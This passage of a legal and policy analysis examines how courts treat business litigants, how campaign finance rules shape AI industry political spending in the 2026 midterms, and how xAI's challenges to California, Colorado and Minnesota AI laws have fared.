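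Adler is right about individual rules. A licensing system that only the richest AI developers could afford would protect them from competition, yet a ruling for a startup that challenged it would count as pro-rich. But a crude rule applied in the same way for 70 years would misclassify cases in every decade, and it is not obvious why that would make the parties' appointees vote less and less alike. The gap also appears in almost every type of case, not only regulatory ones. The economists could accept Adler's second point, since they measure the effects of the justices' votes and make no claim about motives.

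Gulati's worry about students applies to experts too. The standard database of Supreme Court decisions, which the political scientist Harold Spaeth created, labels each one liberal or conservative. Posner, then a federal judge, read 147 business cases without looking at the labels. After weighting the sample to match the full set of cases, he and his coauthors estimated that he disagreed with Spaeth's labels 29 percent of the time.

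The studies all find that Republican appointees and the Court as a whole have moved toward business since the 1950s. Their findings on Democratic appointees differ. Prat and colleagues find them somewhat less favorable to the rich than in 1953. Epstein and Gulati find that Democratic appointees on the Roberts Court voted for business 50 percent of the time. That is more often than Democratic appointees did in any earlier era and more often than Republican appointees did in nearly all of them. An earlier article noted this in its title, *When It Comes to Business, the Right and Left Sides of the Court Agree*.

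Much of the difference probably comes from unanimous cases, which Epstein and Gulati count and the economists do not. In the sample Posner read, 45 percent of the decisions he could classify had no dissent. The TikTok ruling, in which all nine justices ruled against the company, would not appear in the economists' data. Their 70 percent figure therefore describes how Republican appointees vote when the Court divides, not how likely a given justice is to vote for an AI company.

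### Who wins speech cases

Many challenges to AI laws rely on the First Amendment, and in First Amendment cases the change came earlier. *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (Coates, 2015) examined 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly since 1946 and divided them at *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), which struck down a ban on advertising drug prices. Before that decision, businesses won 20 percent of their speech cases and individuals won 41 percent. Afterwards both won about 55 percent. The businesses that won the earlier cases were companies such as newspapers and film distributors, whose product is speech. More recent appeals court cases under *Central Hudson*, the 1980 advertising decision, mostly involve other kinds of companies.

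The Supreme Court figures show that businesses came to win many more First Amendment cases a year, while individuals won no fewer than before. This supports a milder claim than Coates's conclusion that corporations are displacing individuals as the beneficiaries of the First Amendment. Cases involving businesses rose from 1.5 to 2.2 a year, while those involving individuals fell from 4.3 to 3.6. Multiplying these numbers by the win rates shows that businesses went from about one victory every three years to slightly more than one a year, and individuals went from a little under two a year to about two.

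Part of the increase may also reflect how Coates classified the parties. He counted a bookstore or newspaper as a business if its name in the case included a word such as "Incorporated," and otherwise as an individual. An owner who incorporated would have moved from the individual group to the business group, even though the speaker was the same.

### When the government is the opponent

An AI company that challenges a federal regulation faces the federal government, which is harder to beat than most opponents. Epstein and Gulati estimate that a Republican appointee has a 51 percent chance of voting for a business petitioner when the opponent is not the federal government, and a 42 percent chance when it is. For a Democratic appointee, the chance falls from 45 to 35 percent. Epstein, Landes and Posner found a similar effect across all their cases but practically none in those decided five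 to four. The government's advantage may therefore be small in a case that splits the justices along ideological lines, as a dispute over mandatory testing of AI models might.

Business may be winning more often partly because it faces the federal government less often. The government was the opponent in 49 percent of business cases under Warren and only 21 percent under Roberts. Epstein and Gulati consider this part of the explanation, but it can only be a small part. They estimate that facing the government lowers the chance of a vote for business by nine or ten percentage points. Removing that disadvantage from 28 of every 100 cases raises the average chance by less than three points, while the win rate rose by 34 points.

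Sri Srinivasan and Bradley Joondeph argued in 2009 that the early Roberts Court was following the government more than it was favoring business. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, was then a George W. Bush appointee and tended to support companies. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because businesses won between 65 and 73 percent of their cases in each term from 2011 through 2015, when Barack Obama was president.

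The Solicitor General can also file a brief in a case between other parties. In the 2013 study, justices were 15 to 22 percentage points more likely to vote for a business when the Solicitor General filed a brief supporting it, and about 20 points less likely when the brief supported the other side. Nobody knows how much of this is influence, since the Solicitor General may tend to support the side that would have won anyway. If the briefs have any influence, an AI company challenging a state law would benefit from the administration's support.

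Experienced lawyers seem to matter about as much as the government's opposition. In a smaller set of 214 cases between businesses and the federal government from 1980 to 2017, a justice was about 11 percentage points more likely to vote for a business whose lawyer had argued before the Court at least once. The share of businesses with such a lawyer rose from 25 percent under Chief Justice Burger to 77 percent under Chief Justice Roberts. Frontier developers can afford these lawyers, but a small company challenging the same rule might not.

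These estimates concern the federal government, so they are only indirect evidence about suits against California or New York. Most challenges to regulations end in lower courts, which cannot pick their cases as the justices do. Cao (2020) classified federal trial court rulings in regulatory cases from 1970 to 2016 by whether the business or the government won. Judges who used more economic reasoning in their opinions ruled for the business more often, even after Cao accounted for their political ideology.

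## What studies of political spending show

A company that helps elect sympathetic legislators may never have to fight a law in court. The AI industry spent heavily in the 2026 midterms. Researchers have fairly good evidence on whether such spending changes who wins, but they know much less about whether it changes the laws that the winners pass.

### From *Citizens United* to super PACs

*Citizens United* allowed a corporation to pay for its own election advertisements, but a company that attacks a politician in its own name risks offending customers. A ruling two months later gave companies a better option, which was to pay for advertisements through outside groups. SpeechNow, an association funded by individuals, wanted to run advertisements about candidates without coordinating with any of them. Federal law capped each person's gifts to such a group at $5,000 a year. On March 26, 2010,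 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down that limit. The Supreme Court had held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, so the judges reasoned that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt them either. They upheld the group's duty to register and disclose its donors, according to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

SpeechNow took money only from individuals. Another committee, Commonsense Ten, then asked the FEC whether it could also accept unlimited sums from corporations and unions. In *AO 2010-11* (2010), the agency combined the two court rulings and allowed it. Such committees are now called super PACs. Commonsense Ten promised to refuse money from federal contractors, which federal law bars from contributing. That ban affects AI developers that sell to the government, but it does not cover their executives' personal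 money.

On June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court struck down another set of limits, those on how much a political party can spend in coordination with its candidates. For House candidates, the limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600, depending on the state. The six justices in the majority also overruled a 2001 precedent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the limits had weakened parties relative to outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, political action committees of all kinds raised $15.7 billion and parties raised $2.7 billion.

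Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the decision lets donors evade the $7,000 limit on gifts to a candidate. A presidential candidate can set up a joint fund with the national party and 50 state parties. A donor can then write one check for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, which may now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. Kavanaugh replied that the law already treats a gift directed to a candidate through a party as a gift to that candidate, and that disclosure rules make such schemes easy to detect. Kagan's argument is stronger, because a donor and a candidate can understand each other without any written direction.

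The decision does not let super political action committees (super PACs) coordinate with candidates. It also leaves the limits on corporate PACs unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The decision therefore helps wealthy individuals more than it helps corporations.

| Spending on federal elections | Rule in 2009 | Rule in December 2026 |
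|---|---|---|
| A person buys their own advertisements | No limit | No limit |
| A person gives to a group that only spends independently | $5,000 a year | No limit |
| A corporation uses its own funds for independent advertisements urging a vote | Banned | No limit |
| A corporation gives to a candidate from its own funds | Banned | Banned |
| A party spends in coordination with its candidate | Capped | No limit |

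Individuals have had the right in the first row since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which people who blame *Citizens United* for billionaires' political spending often overlook. *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, calculates that more than 80 percent of billionaires' spending on the 2024 elections went through channels that were illegal before the decision. The figure shows how much donors prefer the new channels, but they might have spent the money on politics anyway, since a billionaire could have bought the same advertisements alone. Still, super PACs let donors pool their money and hire one professional staff, so some of the spending is probably new.

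A law that took political rights away only from corporations would not affect the first two rows. The charter laws in Hawaii and Montana, for example, would not stop the founder of an AI company from giving $50 million to a super PAC.

### Whether corporate spending changed who won

*Citizens United* created a natural experiment by forcing about half the states to stop restricting independent spending by corporations in state elections. The other states had no such restrictions, so researchers can use them to estimate what would have happened without the ruling.

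In an invented example, Republicans win 50 percent of races in both groups of states before 2010. Afterwards they win 58 percent in the states that lost their bans and 54 percent in the others. The four-point rise in the second group cannot be due to the ruling, so subtracting it from the eight-point rise in the first group gives an estimated effect of four points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the Republican win rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the law had not changed.

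Klumpp, Mialon and Williams applied the method to 31,080 state legislative races from 2000 through 2010 in *Money Talks* (2012), an early draft of the best-known study. They adjusted for incumbency, direct contributions and lasting differences between states. The ruling appeared to raise a Republican's chance of winning by about two percentage points, an effect that was statistically significant for state houses but not for state senates. In the published version, *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), the estimate for state houses is about four points, and ten or more in several states.

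The change from two points to four suggests that these estimates are imprecise. The draft also covered only one election after the ruling, the Republican landslide of 2010. If states that had banned corporate spending were more responsive to that year's national mood, the estimated effect of the ruling would include part of the landslide. The large number of races reduces this risk less than it seems to, because the law changed for whole states at once and results in the same state move together.

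Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton used the same design in *After Citizens United* (2016), which was published in Electoral Studies in 2020. They also found that Republicans gained and that legislatures became more conservative, but they found no effect on polarization. The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) gives the Republican gain in an earlier version of the study as five percentage points of the seats in an average legislature and three to four points of the vote. The effect varied with the strength of labor unions and with how closely business interests sided with the Republican Party, as one would expect if the money were responsible.

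There is less evidence on the spending itself, because many states did not require outside groups to report it. *Money Talks* cites early work by the law professors Spencer and Wood, who could compare only 18 states. From 2006 to 2010, independent spending rose by 100 percent in the states that lost their bans relative to the others. In North Carolina, which had banned such spending, outside groups spent $2.6 million on the 2010 state elections, nearly 92 percent of it to help Republicans. Three groups connected with the retail executive Art Pope accounted for 72 percent of the total.

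Findings on television advertising are less consistent. Balles (2022), in *Political Advertising by Special Interest Groups and Voter Participation*, found no clear rise in advertising for governors' races after the bans ended. In a later paper, Balles found that the Republican share of advertisements rose by 11 percentage points, and by 16 points in states where only corporations had faced a ban. Because one researcher reached such different results about the same ruling, other researchers' estimates should also be read with wide margins of error.

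Together, the studies make it likely that the ruling helped Republicans in state elections by a few percentage points. They do not establish a similar effect in congressional elections, where candidates are better known and have more money of their own. They also do not show what effect AI companies' spending will have, much of which goes to Democrats or to primaries between members of the same party.

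### Whether legislators repay their supporters

If corporate money elected friendlier legislators, the effect might show up in business taxes. Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, compared the same two groups of states ten years after the ruling and could not detect an effect on tax rates, tax breaks for particular companies or tax revenue. Five extra seats may change policy only where they change who controls the chamber, or companies may have wanted other things more than lower taxes. Akey, Babina and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*, found that incomes from both labor and capital rose in the affected states, which does not fit the idea that companies used their new influence to enrich shareholders at workers' expense.

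Research on direct contributions is older and mostly finds small returns. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), the political scientists Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked why companies don't give far more if contributions can buy government decisions worth hundreds of billions of dollars to them. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They concluded that individuals mostly give to take part in politics, much as they volunteer, and only rarely as an investment.

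Klumpp and colleagues point out that this finding does not show what corporations can achieve with unlimited independent spending. Most of the money in the 2003 data came from individuals, because the law restricted what corporations could give.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, compared companies whose PACs had supported the narrow winner of an election with companies whose PACs had supported the narrow loser. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If a friendly officeholder were worth much to a company, its share price should rise when its candidate won. The study found no average gain, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a large one.

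This is strong evidence against the idea that an ordinary PAC contribution buys the donor a valuable favor. It is weaker evidence on policies that help a whole industry. Suppose a new senator blocks a testing requirement for every frontier developer. Developers that supported the senator's opponent gain as much as those that supported the senator, so comparing them would show no effect. The evidence also concerns contributions from corporate PACs, which can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, whereas a super PAC can spend millions on the same race.

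Campaign donors seem to get more access to members of Congress and their senior staff. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The organization's members who would attend had all donated to campaigns. The organization told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

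The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the difference must come from the word "donor." But they measured access, not votes, and the donors were private citizens, whose right to contribute predates *Citizens United*. The result matters most for technical subjects. Few legislators can judge for themselves how to test a frontier model, so the companies that explain it to them in person may influence the details of a bill without changing anyone's vote on whether to pass it.

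### AI companies on both sides

The AI industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws, and it supports candidates of both parties who agree.

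Meta concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on them, starting in Texas and Illinois, through separate committees for Republicans and Democrats. Meta aimed to elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry.

Anthropic funded the other side, announcing a $20 million donation to Public First Action in February 2026. The group is led by two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. It supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, including transparency rules for frontier developers, and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless strong federal standards replace them.

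The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a state bill regulating frontier AI, as its first target. Public First's allies supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Sledge's analysis of federal filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

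A single race cannot show what effect the money had, since Bores might have lost anyway and some of the spending supported him. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Legislators elsewhere may have concluded instead that writing an AI bill can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If some of them quietly dropped their bills, campaign filings would not record it. This deterrent effect could be larger than any effect on votes, but nobody has measured it.

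AI groups spent much more cautiously in the general election. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, while its network reported $34 million in cash. The group had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says violated disclosure rules. If so, the practice undermines the disclosure that courts have relied on since 2010 when striking down spending limits.

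Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Voters' opposition to data centers influenced several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Their largest general election bet lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First, which opposes these groups and had an interest in portraying the results as a defeat for them, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

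The most widely quoted totals combine AI with cryptocurrency companies. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the side those industries backed lost nine of them. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI groups had put little into contested general election races by late October, so most of this money probably came from crypto, and the figures are weak evidence about AI.

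White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the industries could still advertise a high success rate because they also backed many candidates in safe seats, all of whom won. A hypothetical super PAC that backs 50 certain winners and loses nine of 12 competitive races has a success rate of 85 percent, but that rate does not measure its power to change elections. But if Kalla and Broockman's result carries over to super PACs, a donor may still get more from a grateful senator who would have won anyway than from a narrow loser.

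The losses also do not prove that the advertisements failed to move votes. Super PACs often spend most where their candidate is in trouble, and Republicans were running in a bad year for their party. The losing candidates might have done worse without the money. But the results do rule out the strongest version of the worry about corporate spending, that an industry with enough money can choose who sits in Congress.

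### Whose interest, and whose money

These networks oppose each other, so it is hard to speak of a single corporate interest in AI policy. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future are business rivals, and they disagree about whether states should regulate frontier models. When the two sides advertise against each other, the effects should partly cancel out. This is consistent with the state studies, which found that the effect of outside spending depended on how far business interests united behind one party.

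Companies that oppose each other can still both gain influence at the expense of everyone else. People in the AI industry largely paid for both sides of the AI debate that voters saw in the Manhattan primary. Other groups, such as writers whose work trained the models or towns near new data centers, had no comparable fund. Companies that disagree about state laws may also agree on other matters, such as keeping model weights secret, and then none of them has a reason to pay for the opposing case.

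The court rulings affected each network differently. Brockman gives his own money, so his gifts depend on *SpeechNow* rather than on corporate rights. In 2009 he could have bought advertisements himself, but he could not have given a super PAC more than $5,000 a year. Anthropic's donation is the clearest example of corporate money that *Citizens United* made more useful, because before the ruling a group could not spend such money on advertisements urging a vote in a federal race. For Meta, the ruling's effect varies by state. Texas banned corporate election spending before 2010, but Illinois did not, so Meta could have paid for independent advertisements in Illinois state races without the ruling.

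*Citizens United* had even less effect on lobbying, since companies have long been free to pay people to argue their case to officials. In federal disclosure reports for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's figure covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety, so it spent less than that on AI alone. The reports list the bills lobbyists discussed and the agencies they contacted, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

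## Lawsuits by AI companies against state AI laws

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. None of the three trial judges found the state's law unconstitutional, but Colorado repealed its law before the judge ruled. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, though the court papers use the old name.

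The table adds three suits by other plaintiffs in which a trial court ruled in 2025.

| Case | State law | Main legal theory | Ruling | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | Minnesota ban on certain election deepfakes | First Amendment | Injunction denied, January 2025 | Preliminary |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California duty on large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes | Preemption; First Amendment | Law struck down, August 2025 | Trial court decision on the law's validity |
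| *National Retail Federation v. James* | New York duty to tell shoppers when an algorithm set a price using their personal data | First Amendment | Suit dismissed, October 2025 | Trial court decision on the law's validity |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California duty to publish summaries of training data | First Amendment; trade secrets; vagueness | Injunction denied, March 2026 | Appealed to the Ninth Circuit |
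| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination | Several constitutional claims; equal protection (Justice Department) | None on the law's validity | Enforcement paused by agreement; law later repealed |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools | First Amendment | Injunction denied, September 2026 | Appealed to the Eighth Circuit |

xAI is the only frontier developer among these plaintiffs. OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the California law that xAI challenged, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out.

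### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including those released as early as 2022. The summary must give the data's sources and approximate size, and state whether the data included copyrighted works or personal information. The law does not define how detailed the summary must be. It also sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

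xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets without payment and imposing a duty too vague to follow. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction.

On the speech claim, Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare the models on the market. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data, which would have tied the law to a political controversy. Bernal answered that the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute didn't mention bias. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that he then declined to apply *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising.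 He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and found it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed. Reason quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing," but he did not find a likelihood.

California therefore won mainly because xAI had the burden of proof, and later challengers can quote the order. New York did better in its case, where Judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* to the pricing notice and dismissed the retailers' suit.

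The trade secret claim lacked detail. Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Since OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, xAI would need to explain why an equally general summary would reveal something valuable about Grok. Its best argument is about timing, because AB 2013 covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it. Timing was decisive in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case.

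xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). If the appeals court disagrees and applies strict scrutiny, as it did to X's reports on hate speech and misinformation, its reasoning could also threaten laws that make frontier developers publish safety information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes that danger, but the headline overstates it. The court could simply agree that xAI had offered too little evidence. Even a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes xAI in the case, told Transformer that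 the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures, for example by adding realistic intimate body parts that the original did not show. Each violation, such as a single forbidden image, can cost the company up to $500,000, even if it did not know what the user was doing. xAI says its policies already forbid sexualized images of real people without their consent (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

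xAI argued that the law restricts speech by its content and covers a great deal of lawful speech. Some people with no sympathy for the company agree. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that the ban applies even when the person in the picture consents, so it could cover people who edit photos of themselves. In 2020 Minnesota's own supreme court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and Masnick argues that the legislature could have copied the limits that saved it. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one.

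The trial court did not decide whether these objections were right. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. On July 31 Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited so long. He denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly for the same reason. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. But he found that the balance of harms favored the state "without hesitation," as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

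Frank's approach was unusual for a speech case, but it had precedent in Minnesota. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, another federal judge there had refused to block the state's deepfake law partly because one plaintiff had waited more than a year to sue. Companies that want a quick injunction now have a reason to file soon after a governor signs a bill. But if they sue early, the state can argue that they lack standing because it has not threatened to enforce the law against anyone. Minnesota argued both that xAI had sued too late and that it lacked standing.

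### Claims that need no corporate right

A company can also challenge a state law without relying on any constitutional right of its own. The first way is to argue preemption, since the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law override conflicting state law. Congress can displace state law explicitly, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline fares. A federal statute also displaces a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

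In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged California's deepfake law for platforms, and Musk's company X joined the case. Judge John Mendez struck down the law in August 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, so he did not need to decide whether California's law violated the First Amendment. An AI developer would find Section 230 harder to use, because its own model generates the output.

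Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI safety or training data, so a company challenging a state law on those subjects has little federal law to cite. A state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than federal law. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states lawfully require more.

The second claim rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Frontier developers sell much the same model everywhere, so they can argue that one state's rules end up governing the whole country.

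*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court nonetheless ruled for California. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects outside the state. The Court also rejected, by five to four, the producers' narrower claim that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits. Six justices wanted to keep that balancing test, however, so courts can still apply it.

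*Ross* supports a law like AB 2013, which treats Californian and outside developers alike and requires them only to post a document. A developer would have a better case if a state required it to train a separate model for that state, if two states imposed duties that no single model could satisfy, or if a state tried to regulate a model that nobody offered there.

Someone who sold AI models without incorporating could bring either claim. Stripping corporations of their constitutional rights would therefore leave both intact.

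### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome," and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo, created the task force.

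The order could not cancel any state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's policy. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused because its law barred another appeal. The Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to override the state's rule.

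A developer that stopped publishing its training data summary because of the December order would have no defense if California sued. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains how the administration can block a state law: the Commerce Department identifies the law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge has to grant an injunction. The Justice Department also needs a legal claim, and conflict with the president's policy is not one. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists interference with interstate commerce among the task force's intended grounds, but that claim is hard to win after *Ross*.

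Other parts of the order moved slowly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, the Commerce Department's review was late as of June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that review before considering a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission had missed its deadline for a statement on which state laws federal consumer law overrides. Even if both agencies finished, their standard or statement could override state law only as far as existing statutes allow.

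### How Colorado's law disappeared

The order had singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The law would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring to manage the risk of discrimination and disclose information about it. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive AI law in the country. On April 9, xAI sued to invalidate the law.

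The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It was the department's first intervention in a lawsuit over state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's complaint relied on equal protection, arguing that Colorado forced companies to discriminate and also let them discriminate to promote diversity. It made neither of the structural claims.

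Suppose a hiring model favors applicants who live near the office and therefore rejects more Black applicants than white ones. A law against unintentional discrimination may require the company to fix this. The department argued that the company would then have to take race into account, and that the state may not require it to do so. Colorado could have answered that the company can stop using distance, which doesn't require treating any applicant differently because of race. Federal employment law has also restricted practices with unequal effects since 1971. Justice Scalia suggested in 2009 that such rules might violate equal protection, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

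No court decided xAI's challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI law either. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who was already skeptical of the law, agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the state had written its regulations and the judge had ruled on a later request for an injunction. Within hours, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the pause and the Justice Department's intervention in the suit, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. A compromise bill, SB 26-189, was also circulating that spring. By July 13 the 2024 law was "already repealed," according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

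The Washington Legal Foundation overstates the case when it counts Colorado as the task force's first victory. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. Colorado had already postponed the law once, and efforts to amend it were under way before the federal government got involved. The lawsuit probably helped people who wanted a weaker law, but nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

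The department was more cautious in Minnesota. In a statement filed on August 18, it argued that the nudification ban reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on the injunction. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and a ban on making fake nude pictures of people appears to be such a law.

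### Why states kept legislating

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said this in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Congress had not passed a national law, so a state that waited for one would have had no rule. The threat to funding also looked less serious over time, because by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had withheld money from any state.

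After governors vetoed or otherwise stopped several broad AI bills, sponsors in state legislatures turned to narrower ones on chatbots for children, AI in employment and the prevention of catastrophes. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously. States are also preparing to enforce the laws they have passed. In November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

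### The laws nobody has challenged

No known lawsuit challenges the frontier safety laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) or Illinois (SB 315). In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still discussed such a suit only as a possibility.

The simplest explanation is that complying is easier than suing. These laws mostly require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and several were already publishing them. SB 53 also lets a company remove trade secrets from its public documents, whereas AB 2013 has no such exception, which gave xAI its property claim. A developer that sued would also have to explain to a judge and its customers why it objects to describing how it prevents disasters.

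But the silence may be tactical. If xAI persuades the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013, every other developer gets a stronger case against SB 53 without paying for the lawsuit or taking public blame for it. Developers may also hope that Congress will preempt the state laws. By waiting, they risk being refused a quick injunction, as Judge Frank refused xAI, but they can still raise the argument as a defense if a state tries to fine them. A wave of lawsuits after a broad win for xAI would suggest that they had been waiting. If they still did not sue, low cost would better explain their silence.

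The lack of lawsuits against these laws suggests that AI companies don't go to court over every rule they face, but it isn't evidence that the laws are constitutional.

### What a count of cases leaves out

States won four of the six cases in the table and lost one, and the sixth ended in a repeal. But in three of the four wins, the judge only refused to issue a preliminary injunction, and in the nudification case the judge did not assess the First Amendment claim. Courts decided whether a law was valid only in the California deepfake case and the New York pricing case, and the states won one and lost the other. Two trial court rulings on very different laws are too few to predict how courts will rule on the next AI law.

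The count also treats Colorado as a draw, although it is the only one of xAI's three cases in which the challenged law is gone. The table omits bills that sponsors weakened or abandoned to avoid a lawsuit. A legislator may drop an audit requirement because the state's lawyers expect a First Amendment challenge, because the governor threatens a veto, or because a company's lobbyist has explained that the audit would not work. Court records cannot show which reason applied, but drafts, committee testimony and interviews with the people who changed the text might.

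## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

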